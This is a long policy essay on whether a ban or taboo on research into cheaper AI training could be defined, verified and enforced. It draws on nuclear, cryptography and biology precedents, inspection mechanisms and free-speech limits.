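If *p* is one in 10,000, the yearly chance rises from 0.1% with ten groups to about 10% with a thousand and 63% with ten thousand, even if no group becomes more reckless.

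Bostrom assumes a world in a "semi-anarchic default condition", where governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly breaking the law, no reliable system makes countries cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilization even if they suffered badly for it. He uses the story to explain what a vulnerable world would be like, and leaves open whether the real world is vulnerable. The economist Robin Hanson objected in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that people who look for new benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for new harms. His objection is easy to understand, since Bostrom's own story includes raids and executions.

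A ban on research into cheaper AI training would have some advantages over Szilard's attempt at secrecy. In the story, Szilard has already found the secret when he tries to suppress it, and it fits into one sentence. Supporters of an AI ban want to stop research before anyone finds a way to build superintelligence cheaply, which may take many separate advances. Governments could also explain the ban in public, because saying that cheap superintelligence would be dangerous doesn't tell anyone how to build it.

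Superintelligence could be worse than Bostrom's bombs in another way. The bombs are a threat because some people want to use them. If nobody could control a superintelligent system, a well-meaning builder could cause the same disaster as a malicious one.

But Bostrom's story assumes the most important fact, that an easy bomb exists. Whether anyone could ever train superintelligence on ordinary computers is an open question about AI, and we can't answer it with a story about nuclear weapons. The story shows only that, if the answer turns out to be yes, a government would be in a much better position if it had acted before then.

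### Gibbons's objection and the best reply

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She examines three of them: who has the authority to launch weapons or release models, what safety means in each field, and the idea that AI needs its own Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first atomic bombs.

Gibbons finds the comparison partly useful for thinking about authority. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a powerful model. In both cases, many people worry about giving one person so much responsibility. But a nuclear weapon kills directly, whereas a released model does most of its harm later, when other people misuse it. Rules for a single launch decision don't cover what millions of users might do after a model is released.

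The Manhattan Project comparison has had more influence on policy. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a program on that scale to race for advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons, by contrast, wants the government to have more time to deal with the dangers of advanced AI. Some people use nuclear history to argue for building AI faster, and others to argue for banning the research. Each side picks the part of that history that suits it, so we can't use it to decide which side is right.

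The best reply to critics of the comparison is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list but finds that the comparison can be useful without a close match. Researchers can use it to borrow concepts such as deterrence, discuss ambitious proposals more easily, and see what may fail. For instance, Toby Ord, one of the reviewed writers, uses Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue that an AI project could not count on secrecy to preserve its lead. Other reviewed writers warn that secrecy can damage the trust that countries need to cooperate.

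Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues that people who want to verify limits on AI can learn from the long and difficult history of verifying limits on nuclear weapons. One lesson is to prepare the technical work even when an agreement looks unlikely. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI domestically is more urgent than building international frameworks.

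These replies convincingly defend studying nuclear history, but they don't support the stronger argument that a taboo on cheaper AI training would work because a taboo on cheaper nuclear weapons did. Hatz distinguishes between learning from a precedent and copying its policies, and copying does require a close match. The match is poor on the features that matter most for cheap training, and the nuclear taboo on research was weaker than the argument's proponents suppose.

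### Cryptography as a rival comparison

Cryptography, the science of secret codes, resembles AI research more closely than nuclear weapons research does in some ways. It consists of mathematics and software, runs on ordinary computers, and is something businesses want. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition for much of the Cold War and required a license to export it.

In cryptography, secrecy failed first. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1973 what became known as the RSA method, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it independently in 1977 and published it. The secret had lasted about four years, even though hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies had worked on the problem before.

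Export controls on encryption lasted longer. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. The rules didn't cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, and people overseas could scan it back into a computer.

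Large companies mostly obeyed. They sold foreign customers web browsers with 40-bit keys, which allow about a trillion combinations, while Americans could use much longer ones. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of these weak keys in eight days with borrowed computer time. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and some judges found that source code was protected speech. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and lifted most of the remaining restrictions in 2000. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using the weakened encryption.

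The history of US encryption controls is a warning for anyone who wants to restrict a commercially valuable idea. The controls affected companies far more than hobbyists, one country couldn't enforce them worldwide, and they left ordinary users less secure. But this history is weaker evidence against a ban on cheaper AI training than it first appears. The US government mainly restricted exports, while academics in America kept publishing. Other countries never agreed to forbid the research. And strong encryption protects banks, shoppers and dissidents, so the government could drop the controls without risking a catastrophe. If officials had believed that one more paper on encryption might kill everyone, they would probably have tried harder to stop it, though their failure to contain RSA suggests that this might not have been enough.

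Frontier AI also still depends on large numbers of chips, while encryption never depended on anything comparable. For now, AI lies between nuclear weapons and cryptography, and it moves closer to cryptography as training gets cheaper.

### What the comparison can support

Nuclear history supports three conclusions well. Governments can slow the spread of a dangerous technology for decades if it needs something rare, large and hard to make. They should worry more about research that makes the rare thing easier to get than about research that explains how to use it. They also have to act early. Controls on centrifuge research began after engineers had openly solved the main problems. Together these conclusions make a reasonable case for controlling chips now and watching research that could make those controls useless.

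The argument for a ban also rests on claims that nuclear history can't establish. Supporters have to show that superintelligence would be dangerous enough to justify a ban. Physicists could calculate the power of an atomic bomb before they built one, but AI researchers have no such calculation for superintelligence. Supporters also need evidence from measurements of AI progress that training costs could fall far enough for small groups to build it. Finally, they have to show that a ban would slow that fall substantially. Inspectors would need a workable definition of the forbidden research and some way of finding it.

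## Whether the forbidden research could be defined and detected

An inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, but no instrument shows whether a research project will bring superintelligence closer. A ban therefore has to describe the forbidden work in words that scientists can follow and officials can enforce, and officials then have to find the people who do it anyway.

### Four cases near the line

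Under Article VIII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the test for research on training methods is whether it would significantly advance AI toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute needed. The table applies that test to four kinds of research, with a clear case and a doubtful case of each.

| Research | Clear version | Version a regulator would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
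| A better optimizer | Halves the compute for training large language models: restricted | Speeds up small image models and might work on language models |
| A cheaper way to run finished models | Stores answers to repeated questions: allowed | Makes every answer cheaper, including the practice answers a model produces in training |
| A data-filtering method | Removes images of child abuse: allowed | Sorts text by quality and subject, for safety or for efficiency |
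| An interpretability result | Explains why a model lied: allowed | Explains how a model learns, and so suggests a faster way to train it |

An optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights after each batch of training data. Researchers may not know at first how much compute a new optimizer saves or which models it works on. Keller Jordan described the optimizer Muon in a December 2024 blog post, after using it to train small image and text models in record time. Two months later the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported that Muon roughly halved the compute needed to train language models. An official who had seen only the image results would have had little reason to object.

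The draft is less clear about running finished models. Its four categories mention training methods and chips, but Scher and colleagues say in their notes that a ban should also cover algorithms for inference (running a model). Training and inference overlap, because a model produces huge numbers of practice answers during reinforcement learning, so a cheaper way to produce answers also makes training cheaper. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to check whether AI companies are slowing down. They would count a company's own use of its models as work on capabilities whenever that use helps to train better ones.

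Filtering is harder to classify because the same software can serve opposite purposes. The draft's definition of training methods includes selecting data, so it covers a filter that lets a model learn as much from less text. But companies also filter out illegal images, and governments might want them to filter out material that would make a model good at AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests simpler rules, such as limits on how much AI-written text developers may use, which models may write it or what subjects it may cover. Inspectors could check those more easily, but the rules wouldn't cover a clever way of selecting human writing.

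Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model, often to make it safer. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a transformer that find an earlier passage like the current one and copy what came next. Later that year a team based mostly at Stanford used a copying task inspired by this work to design H3, a network meant to handle long texts with less computation. Article VIII has no exemption for safety research. A regulator could call such a project "controlled" and let it continue under supervision, or ban it once somebody noticed that it reduced computation. Dean and Larsen's rule is stricter and covers any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This removes the ambiguity but treats some useful safety research as a danger.

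The officials who made these decisions would have a lot of discretion. The AI Futures Project warns, about a different proposal, that rules based on subjective judgments of risk are vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. A fixed list of banned methods would give officials less discretion, but it couldn't include methods that hadn't been invented yet.

### Small experiments and large runs

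Scher's paper leaves open which research should be forbidden and raises the question of how governments could check compliance. The evidence most awkward for a ban comes from a 2025 paper by Barnett on the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed about half of those innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or, counting total operations, around 10^21 FLOP.

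The draft agreement would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored and would require no approval for training runs of up to 10^22 FLOP. Eight H100s, half the cluster limit, could complete a run of 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the training limit, in about three days at half of full speed. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $1,100. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s effectively undetectable and knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

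Researchers need big clusters to learn which ideas belong in a frontier model, though, and big clusters are easier to find than small ones. Scher cites an interview in which Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer of Google explained that many ideas do well in small experiments but disappoint in larger ones. Some of the most important methods also save far more in large runs than in small ones.

Scher would have inspectors review the code of training runs on monitored clusters. People who had discovered a method in secret would want to use it where the chips are, so the review could reveal the unfamiliar method. It would not catch anyone who both found and used a method at a site that inspectors didn't know about.

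How well these checks protect against a hidden group depends on what it wants to build. If it wants a frontier model, it needs a large data center, whether secret or not. If a small training run is enough, it can test its methods at that scale and doesn't need large experiments that could expose it. The checks would therefore work best while training a dangerous model still takes far more computing power than a small cluster has.

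### How many people could do the work

Governments could track people as well as chips. The table gives estimates collected by Scher and colleagues, and adds the number of inspectors needed to interview everyone once a year if each can do 100 interviews.

| Group | Approximate size | Inspectors needed |
|---|---|---|
| People one industry leader would trust to develop a frontier model | Fewer than 150 | 2 |
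| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 50 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | Tens of thousands or more |

David Luan gave the smallest figure in 2025, when he ran Amazon's AGI research lab. Scher and colleagues estimated the staff of the top companies by adding up the contributors listed for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. They got a total of 2,708 and roughly doubled it to allow for companies that don't publish such lists.

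Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of how many people matter to frontier research. Interviewing that many would be a large but feasible program. Barnett thinks the small number would also help because a government might struggle to recruit top researchers for a secret project without anyone noticing. But interviews would achieve much less if researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if people outside the known groups could make the important discoveries.

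### Ways to check compliance

Scher's paper lists 28 mechanisms, sorted by what they would monitor. A few, such as teaching researchers the rules, would prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Mechanisms | Examples | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers | The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects |
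| Declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI that reviews code | Federal inspectors have worked full-time at every US nuclear power plant since 1978 |
| Declared chips | 5 | Reviews of training code, monitoring of what people use models for | Cloud companies offer tools that detect unauthorized cryptocurrency mining |
| The spread of methods and models | 3 | Better security for model weights, secrecy about algorithms | In 2013 an international export control group added hacking software to its list |

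Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of detecting covert projects. The Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and Scher suggests also offering asylum to informants and their families. Larger projects are more likely to be exposed. If each member of staff has an independent 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 10% for a team of five and 64% for a team of fifty. A government could lower those chances by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families.

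Inspectors could follow up a tip with a search. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the host can't refuse, but no country has ever used this right. The draft AI agreement allows up to 20 such inspections a year in each country, but only with the consensus of an Executive Council that includes the United States and China. Either could presumably block inspections of its own sites, which are the ones the other would worry about most.

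Known AI companies are easier to monitor. An automated reviewer could read all of a company's research code and report to inspectors only that it had found, say, a new training algorithm. The inspectors would have to make sure that the reviewer was given all the code and that it was competent and hard to fool.

Dean and Larsen propose that each company log all its computing jobs, classify them, and publish the totals about every two weeks. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities, and an outside auditor would check the report. They think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tried to cheat. That is accurate enough to confirm that a company has slowed down. But if the 6% is a share of total compute, a company with a million H100-equivalents could misreport the use of 60,000 of them,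 and half of the innovations Barnett studied needed fewer than eight.

Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem because their owners could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that do research. AI projects leave fewer physical traces than past weapons programs did. Chips and data centers are the only conspicuous inputs, and research needs relatively few chips.

### How much research would continue

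Detection doesn't have to be perfect, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Yudkowsky and Soares are much more optimistic. They guess that a ban on publishing would deter 99.9% of people, though a share of people isn't directly comparable to a share of effort.

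A tenth of the effort might produce more than a tenth of the progress, because large research communities duplicate work and spend time on weaker ideas. The table shows how long compute needs would take to fall a hundredfold, enough for 16 H100s to match a 10^26 FLOP model in two years of training. In the middle columns, progress falls in proportion to effort. In the last two, each tenfold cut in effort slows progress only 2.5-fold. This applies Eli Lifland's assumption about compute for experiments to all research effort.

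| Effort that continues | Proportional, from 3× a year | Proportional, from 60× a year | Slower decline, from 3× a year | Slower decline, from 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4.2 years | 1.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 11 years | 10 years | 2.8 years |
| 1% | 420 years | 110 years | 26 years | 7 years |

A leaky ban could therefore gain anywhere from less than two years to decades. The worst case combines the fastest estimate of progress with the assumption that cutting research effort slows progress only slightly. That combination is somewhat doubtful, because the fastest estimates come from a period of enormous investment. The calculation also leaves out sudden breakthroughs and assumes that people still do most of the research.

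### When AI systems do the research

That last assumption is getting weaker. OpenAI estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

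The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users among the researchers ran up bills of $23,000 a day. People still choose the research priorities and judge the results, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), but the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

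The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks on its review, interviewed about 15 employees, and found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance explains about 80% of this speedup. Estimates of the speedup range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and the figure falls to 1.4 if the data include other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop further acceleration.

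METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Inspectors enforcing a research ban would have the same difficulty, because proof that a company has found a better method can reveal the method.

For now, a covert project needs both experts and chips. Scher points out that once AI can do the research by itself, such a project will need only chips. Inspectors would then learn less from interviews, and the project would have fewer employees who might report it.

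Automating AI research would help inspectors in one way, because monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. AI companies already screen requests for help with weapons, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list without much trouble. Proving to a foreign government that the screening covers every use would be much harder. The screening would also have to cover nearly all relevant chips, because running a model takes so few of them.

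Governments could instead try to prevent anyone from building AI that can do AI research. Scher suggests, for example, capping computer code at 5% of a model's training data and requiring the finished model to score below a limit on tests of AI research. But evaluators can't yet establish the most a model can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that AI research abilities are getting harder to measure.

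The think tank IFP has a more permissive proposal, which would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move resources into applications or safety work. This avoids a general ban on research, though officials would still have to decide which activities count.

### Free speech and the monitoring of researchers

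In the United States, a ban on publishing would have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially reluctant to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. The *Progressive* case left open whether the government can stop the publication of nuclear secrets. A treaty wouldn't remove the problem, because it can't override constitutional rights.

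Other parts of a ban would be easier to defend. The government can regulate the activity of running large training experiments, and it can attach conditions to research grants. In 2010 the Supreme Court also upheld a law against giving training or expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even though the advice was speech. But that law applied to people working with particular groups, while a ban on publishing training methods would apply to everyone.

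Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could build on existing rules. Under export law, an American who shares controlled technology with a foreign colleague may need a license, even if both are in the same building. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid patent applicants from disclosing or using their inventions, and it has done so hundreds of times in cryptography. Neither rule would do much about a method posted online, because export rules generally exempt published information and secrecy orders apply only to patent applicants.

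Monitoring researchers raises separate objections. Scher's list includes tracking software on work computers, secure offices without personal phones, sting operations and lie detector tests. The CIA and NSA already require these tests, but scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these measures to persecute opponents or suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could harm research they did not intend to restrict.

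Paying researchers to do something else would be gentler. Since 1994 the International Science and Technology Center has funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists to give them less reason to sell their skills. Scher and colleagues see it as a possible model for helping AI researchers who lose their jobs under a ban, though matching AI companies' salaries would be expensive.

A ban might also have to control many more people than nuclear secrecy does. In the 2026 discussion with Oliver Habryka, Nick Tarleton argued that very few people want to improve nuclear weapons on their own, whereas many would pursue AI research independently if institutions had to stop. Preventing them would require more restrictions on speech. Habryka agreed that more people would be interested, but thought stopping large industrial investment would probably be enough. Tarleton was less sure, and gave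 more weight to the chance that theorists could discover a much more efficient kind of AI without big experiments.

Barnett's finding partly supports Tarleton, since a determined individual could afford many of the experiments. But the small experiments behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were done in a field full of paid researchers, and companies with large clusters then picked out the ideas that worked. Without those companies, independent researchers would probably make much slower progress on today's kind of AI. We can learn little from past experiments about a new kind of AI that came mainly from theory, and stopping investment might not be enough in that case.

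### What a trial would have to show

Governments could test much of this before agreeing to a ban. To test the definition, American and Chinese reviewers could separately classify the same few hundred unpublished projects as forbidden or allowed, including doubtful cases like those in the first table. A year later, they could check which projects had reduced training costs. If the reviewers had often disagreed, or had missed the projects that reduced costs, the definition would need more work.

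The trial would also have to measure false alarms. Suppose reviewers screen 100,000 projects a year, of which 1,000 break the rules. If they catch 90% of the violations and wrongly flag 5% of the legitimate projects, they will flag 900 violations and 4,950 legitimate projects. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would reduce the number of legitimate projects flagged to 495. Scientists might tolerate a short automated check, but thousands of mistaken investigations a year would turn many of them against the system.

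A blind exercise could test detection. A volunteer company would let a small team carry out a harmless project that the trial's rules forbade, without telling the inspectors whether or where it was happening. Repeating the exercise would give an estimate of the chance of getting caught, which determines how large a penalty has to be to deter violations. A precise estimate would take many repetitions. If inspectors found 15 of 20 projects, for example, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The company would also have to agree that the inspectors had seen enough without learning its methods. The inspectors might need to see material with fewer redactions than METR accepted.

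A government could hide several harmless computing sites of different sizes and ask an ally's intelligence agencies to locate them. This would test how well inspectors would find a program that a government was hiding, which exercises with volunteers can't show. If the agencies found the large sites but missed the small ones, other countries could trust a ban only while dangerous training still needed large sites.

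## Whether researchers would come to treat it as taboo

Inspectors would probably miss many small experiments, but the experimenters' colleagues might notice them. If AI researchers came to see work on cheaper training as shameful, fewer would try it, and those who did would struggle to find students, money and help. Supporters of a ban hope for this. The "nuclear taboo" is against using nuclear weapons, and research on them never stopped, though the phrase makes it sound as if physicists had come to shun that research.

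### What a taboo adds to a law

A taboo is a shared norm that makes an act shameful to do or propose, whether or not it is illegal. People readily admit to speeding, which is illegal almost everywhere, but hardly anyone tells jokes at a stranger's funeral, even though doing so is usually legal.

A taboo works through a person's conscience and pressure from those around them, so it doesn't need police and courts as a law does. It can also make a law easier to enforce by making people more willing to report violations. In the earlier example of a secret team of five, if shame raised each member's yearly chance of reporting the project from 2% to 10%, the chance that at least one of them would report it in a given year would rise from about 10% to 41%.

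Taboos are hard to predict, even from good surveys. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why with a simple model. Suppose each of 100 researchers will refuse some kind of work once enough others have refused. One refuses regardless, another refuses after one other person has, another after two, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up refusing. But if the researcher who was waiting for one person waits for two instead, nobody follows the first refuser, even though average opinion has barely changed.

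### What the nuclear taboo covers

The standard account of the nuclear taboo, political scientist Nina Tannenwald's *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), defines it as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. She distinguishes the taboo, which is the belief that first use would be wrong, from the fact that nobody has used the weapons since 1945. She notes that it isn't a law, and that it doesn't entirely forbid countries from acquiring nuclear weapons or openly preparing to use them. In this it differs from the Hindu taboo on eating beef, for example.

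The nuclear taboo doesn't cover testing either. Tannenwald, in *The Nuclear Taboo*, counts only dropping or launching the weapons as use, and describes how the taboo grew while arsenals grew to nearly 70,000 weapons in the 1980s. Governments have set off more than 2,000 test explosions. Over those decades, weapons designers made bombs smaller, lighter and more efficient, and their governments honored them for it. President Kennedy gave Edward Teller, a leading figure behind the hydrogen bomb, the Enrico Fermi Award in 1962. Secrecy laws limited who could learn the results, but the people who did the work were not generally ashamed of it.

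An AI version of this taboo would let companies train and keep a superintelligence, as long as they weren't the first to use one against anyone. That wouldn't reassure people who think the danger begins when someone builds one.

Tannenwald's history gives supporters of a research taboo some encouragement, because it shows that a taboo can form even when powerful governments oppose it. In the 1950s senior American officials expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons, and the US government resisted attempts to ban their use. The pressure for a taboo came largely from a popular antinuclear movement, the United Nations and countries without the bomb. VCDNP's *International Norms, Nuclear Taboo, and the Risk of Use of Nuclear Weapons* summarizes a later talk in which Tannenwald called stigmatizing the bomb the disarmament movement's most important contribution.

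Tannenwald argues that the taboo is a necessary part of why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945, though not the whole explanation. Skeptics think fear of retaliation explains it, but she points out that the United States also held back in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The antinuclear movement also had two advantages that a campaign against cheaper training would lack. It could appeal to an old moral rule against killing noncombatants, and everyone can tell whether a country has used a nuclear weapon. Publishing a method that cuts training compute by 15% kills nobody, and there is no obvious point at which reducing compute becomes shameful.

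### Three cases from biology

Biologists have come closer to a taboo on research. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might give bacteria new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria, and the most dangerous would have to wait.

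The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and could cut off funding to anyone who broke them. Congress never made them law, but companies generally followed them. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the agency had approved it, then destroyed the results. The feared accidents did not happen, and the agency relaxed the rules. Soviet scientists had attended Asilomar, but their government was already building a secret program to apply genetic engineering to biological weapons.

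The Asilomar episode in recombinant DNA research shows that a research community can stop quickly when its leaders ask. But the full pause lasted only months, researchers accepted it as a way to resume work safely, and the research is now routine.

The taboo on heritable genome editing, meaning changes to embryos that a child would pass on, has lasted longer. In December 2015 the organizers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to create edited babies until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed, but they supported laboratory research on embryos. Many countries already prohibited the procedure, and Congress stopped the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try it. Chinese rules also forbade it but set no clear penalties.

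In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited to resist HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, his university fired him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Several American scientists had known about his plans or the pregnancy, and some had urged him not to go ahead, but none alerted the public. Inspectors of AI research would need scientists who disapprove of a project to report it.

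Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, offers this taboo as a model in Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026). Bourgon says tens of thousands of people could do such work single-handedly, but those who get caught lose their funding and their colleagues' respect. He concludes that a halt to superintelligence could succeed without surveillance of everybody. He Jiankui's case supports Bourgon's point about punishment. But producing an edited baby takes a fertility clinic, doctors and willing parents, so nobody can really do it alone. A person with a few chips and a new training method needs far less help.

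The genome taboo also covers making edited babies but not developing the tools. Scientists keep publishing cheaper and more accurate ways to edit genes, and in 2020 two of the inventors of the CRISPR editing method won a Nobel Prize. Research on better gene editing is the closest equivalent to research on cheaper AI training. Even the taboo on edited babies has come under pressure. In 2025 an American startup called Preventive raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

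Mirror life is the best precedent for stopping research before a dangerous product exists. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, but life uses mainly one form of each. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this in *Science*. They asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to fund the work, unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe. One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working toward a mirror cell and gave up the project.

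No law backed the scientists' call not to create mirror bacteria, though in 2025 a UNESCO ethics committee recommended a moratorium. Researchers have followed the call so far, but this has been easy because the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They also wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, since some could become long-lasting drugs. Researchers now disagree about where to stop. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, would help make such drugs but would also be a step toward a mirror cell.

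### Whether the same conditions exist for AI

| What made restraint easier | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Edited babies | Mirror bacteria | Cheaper AI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people to persuade | A small number of laboratories | Many laboratories, but clinics have to cooperate | A handful of groups | Tens of thousands of specialists |
| Little money at stake | Hardly any industry yet | A few startups | Almost none | Billions of dollars a year |
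| A harm that people can picture | A new germ escapes | A child is born damaged | An infection that nothing can fight | Someone else may one day build superintelligence |
| Something else to do instead | Use safer bacteria | Test embryos, or treat patients after birth | Make mirror molecules | Study safety or applications, or buy more chips |

Money is the biggest obstacle to a taboo on research that makes training cheaper. An AI company would give up savings it could use this year, whereas the biologists who gave up work on mirror life lost a distant possibility. Individual researchers have decent alternatives, since they can move to safety research or medical AI without leaving the field, but a company's alternatives are poor because it would have to spend more on chips to make up for the better training method.

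Several uncertain steps also separate the research from the harm. To see the work as harmful, an AI researcher who halves the cost of training has to believe that the method will spread, that it will help somebody build superintelligence, and that superintelligence will be catastrophic. If the researcher gives each step an even chance, the chance of all three is one in eight. That would still be a terrible risk to take with everyone's life, but people rarely feel ashamed of an outcome that they consider unlikely and that others would have to bring about.

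Some of the biologists who called for restraint would otherwise have done the research themselves. A comparable appeal on AI would have to come from the people who design training methods at the leading companies, rather than from MIRI, which has less to give up and fewer colleagues to disappoint.

### What stigma might do

In the 2026 discussion about training superintelligence on a laptop, Oliver Habryka argued that stigma would affect where talented people work and where investors put their money. People are keener to improve AI algorithms than nuclear weapons, Habryka said, and much of that difference may come from the stigma attached to nuclear weapons. Stigma and regulation would support each other. Habryka expects no stigma by default, in which case investors' interests would block regulation. If stigma took hold but later collapsed, the danger would return sooner than before, because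 other sciences would have advanced in the meantime.

Nick Tarleton agreed that stigma would reduce the force needed to stop independent researchers, and said that people had only very recently begun to treat it as essential to a pause. But Tarleton still worried about theorists who don't need large experiments.

TsviBT, a blogger who writes about AI risk, worried that stigma might keep large investors away and greatly slow the visible, final stages of development, but barely slow the basic research that matters most. Experts who understood the theory might still see the danger coming, but the public would get less warning because there would be fewer alarming demonstrations and less economic upheaval. Habryka thought the disagreement was ultimately about whether today's learning systems are on the path to superintelligence. Driving away industrial money removes most of the danger if they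 are, but otherwise it mostly removes the warning signs.

TsviBT still sees a use for stigma, and would aim it at the theorists as well. Under that stigma, a professor doing cutting-edge work on general-purpose AI would read in the newspaper that the work is very bad, then lose students, be avoided by colleagues and finally lose government funding. Anyone with an idea about building such AI would be afraid to discuss it, which would make long projects far harder. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay in favor of enhancing human intelligence, already lists this research next to selling cigarettes and leaded gasoline.

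Another participant doubted that this would be enough. They argued that ordinary wishful thinking can make superintelligence look good for humanity, whereas almost nobody can persuade themselves that starting a pandemic would be good. TsviBT partly agreed, but hoped that explaining the risks and offering people other hopeful projects would change this.

The essay *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* is more optimistic (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks). It predicts that regulation would delay AI only slightly but that stigma could delay it for a long time. If the public saw AI researchers as it sees white nationalists, the essay argues, anyone sensitive to social pressure would quit. The people left would be those who care least what others think, which is worrying if the work is dangerous, but there might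 be too few of them to make much progress.

Such a broad stigma would affect many people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. In a separate exchange, Habryka wanted the stigma to fall on those responsible for frontier development, and to spare people who build self-driving cars or try to stop dangerous AI. Efficiency research is hard to classify this way, because a graduate student who makes small models train faster doesn't work on frontier development, but a frontier company may use the result within months.

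### How AI researchers behave now

The leading American companies publish few of their training methods, but they have strong commercial reasons for secrecy, and they keep developing and using the methods in private. MIRI, which had no product to protect, is a better example of restraint. In 2018 it began keeping most of its new research private by default, partly from concern that the results might speed up dangerous AI.

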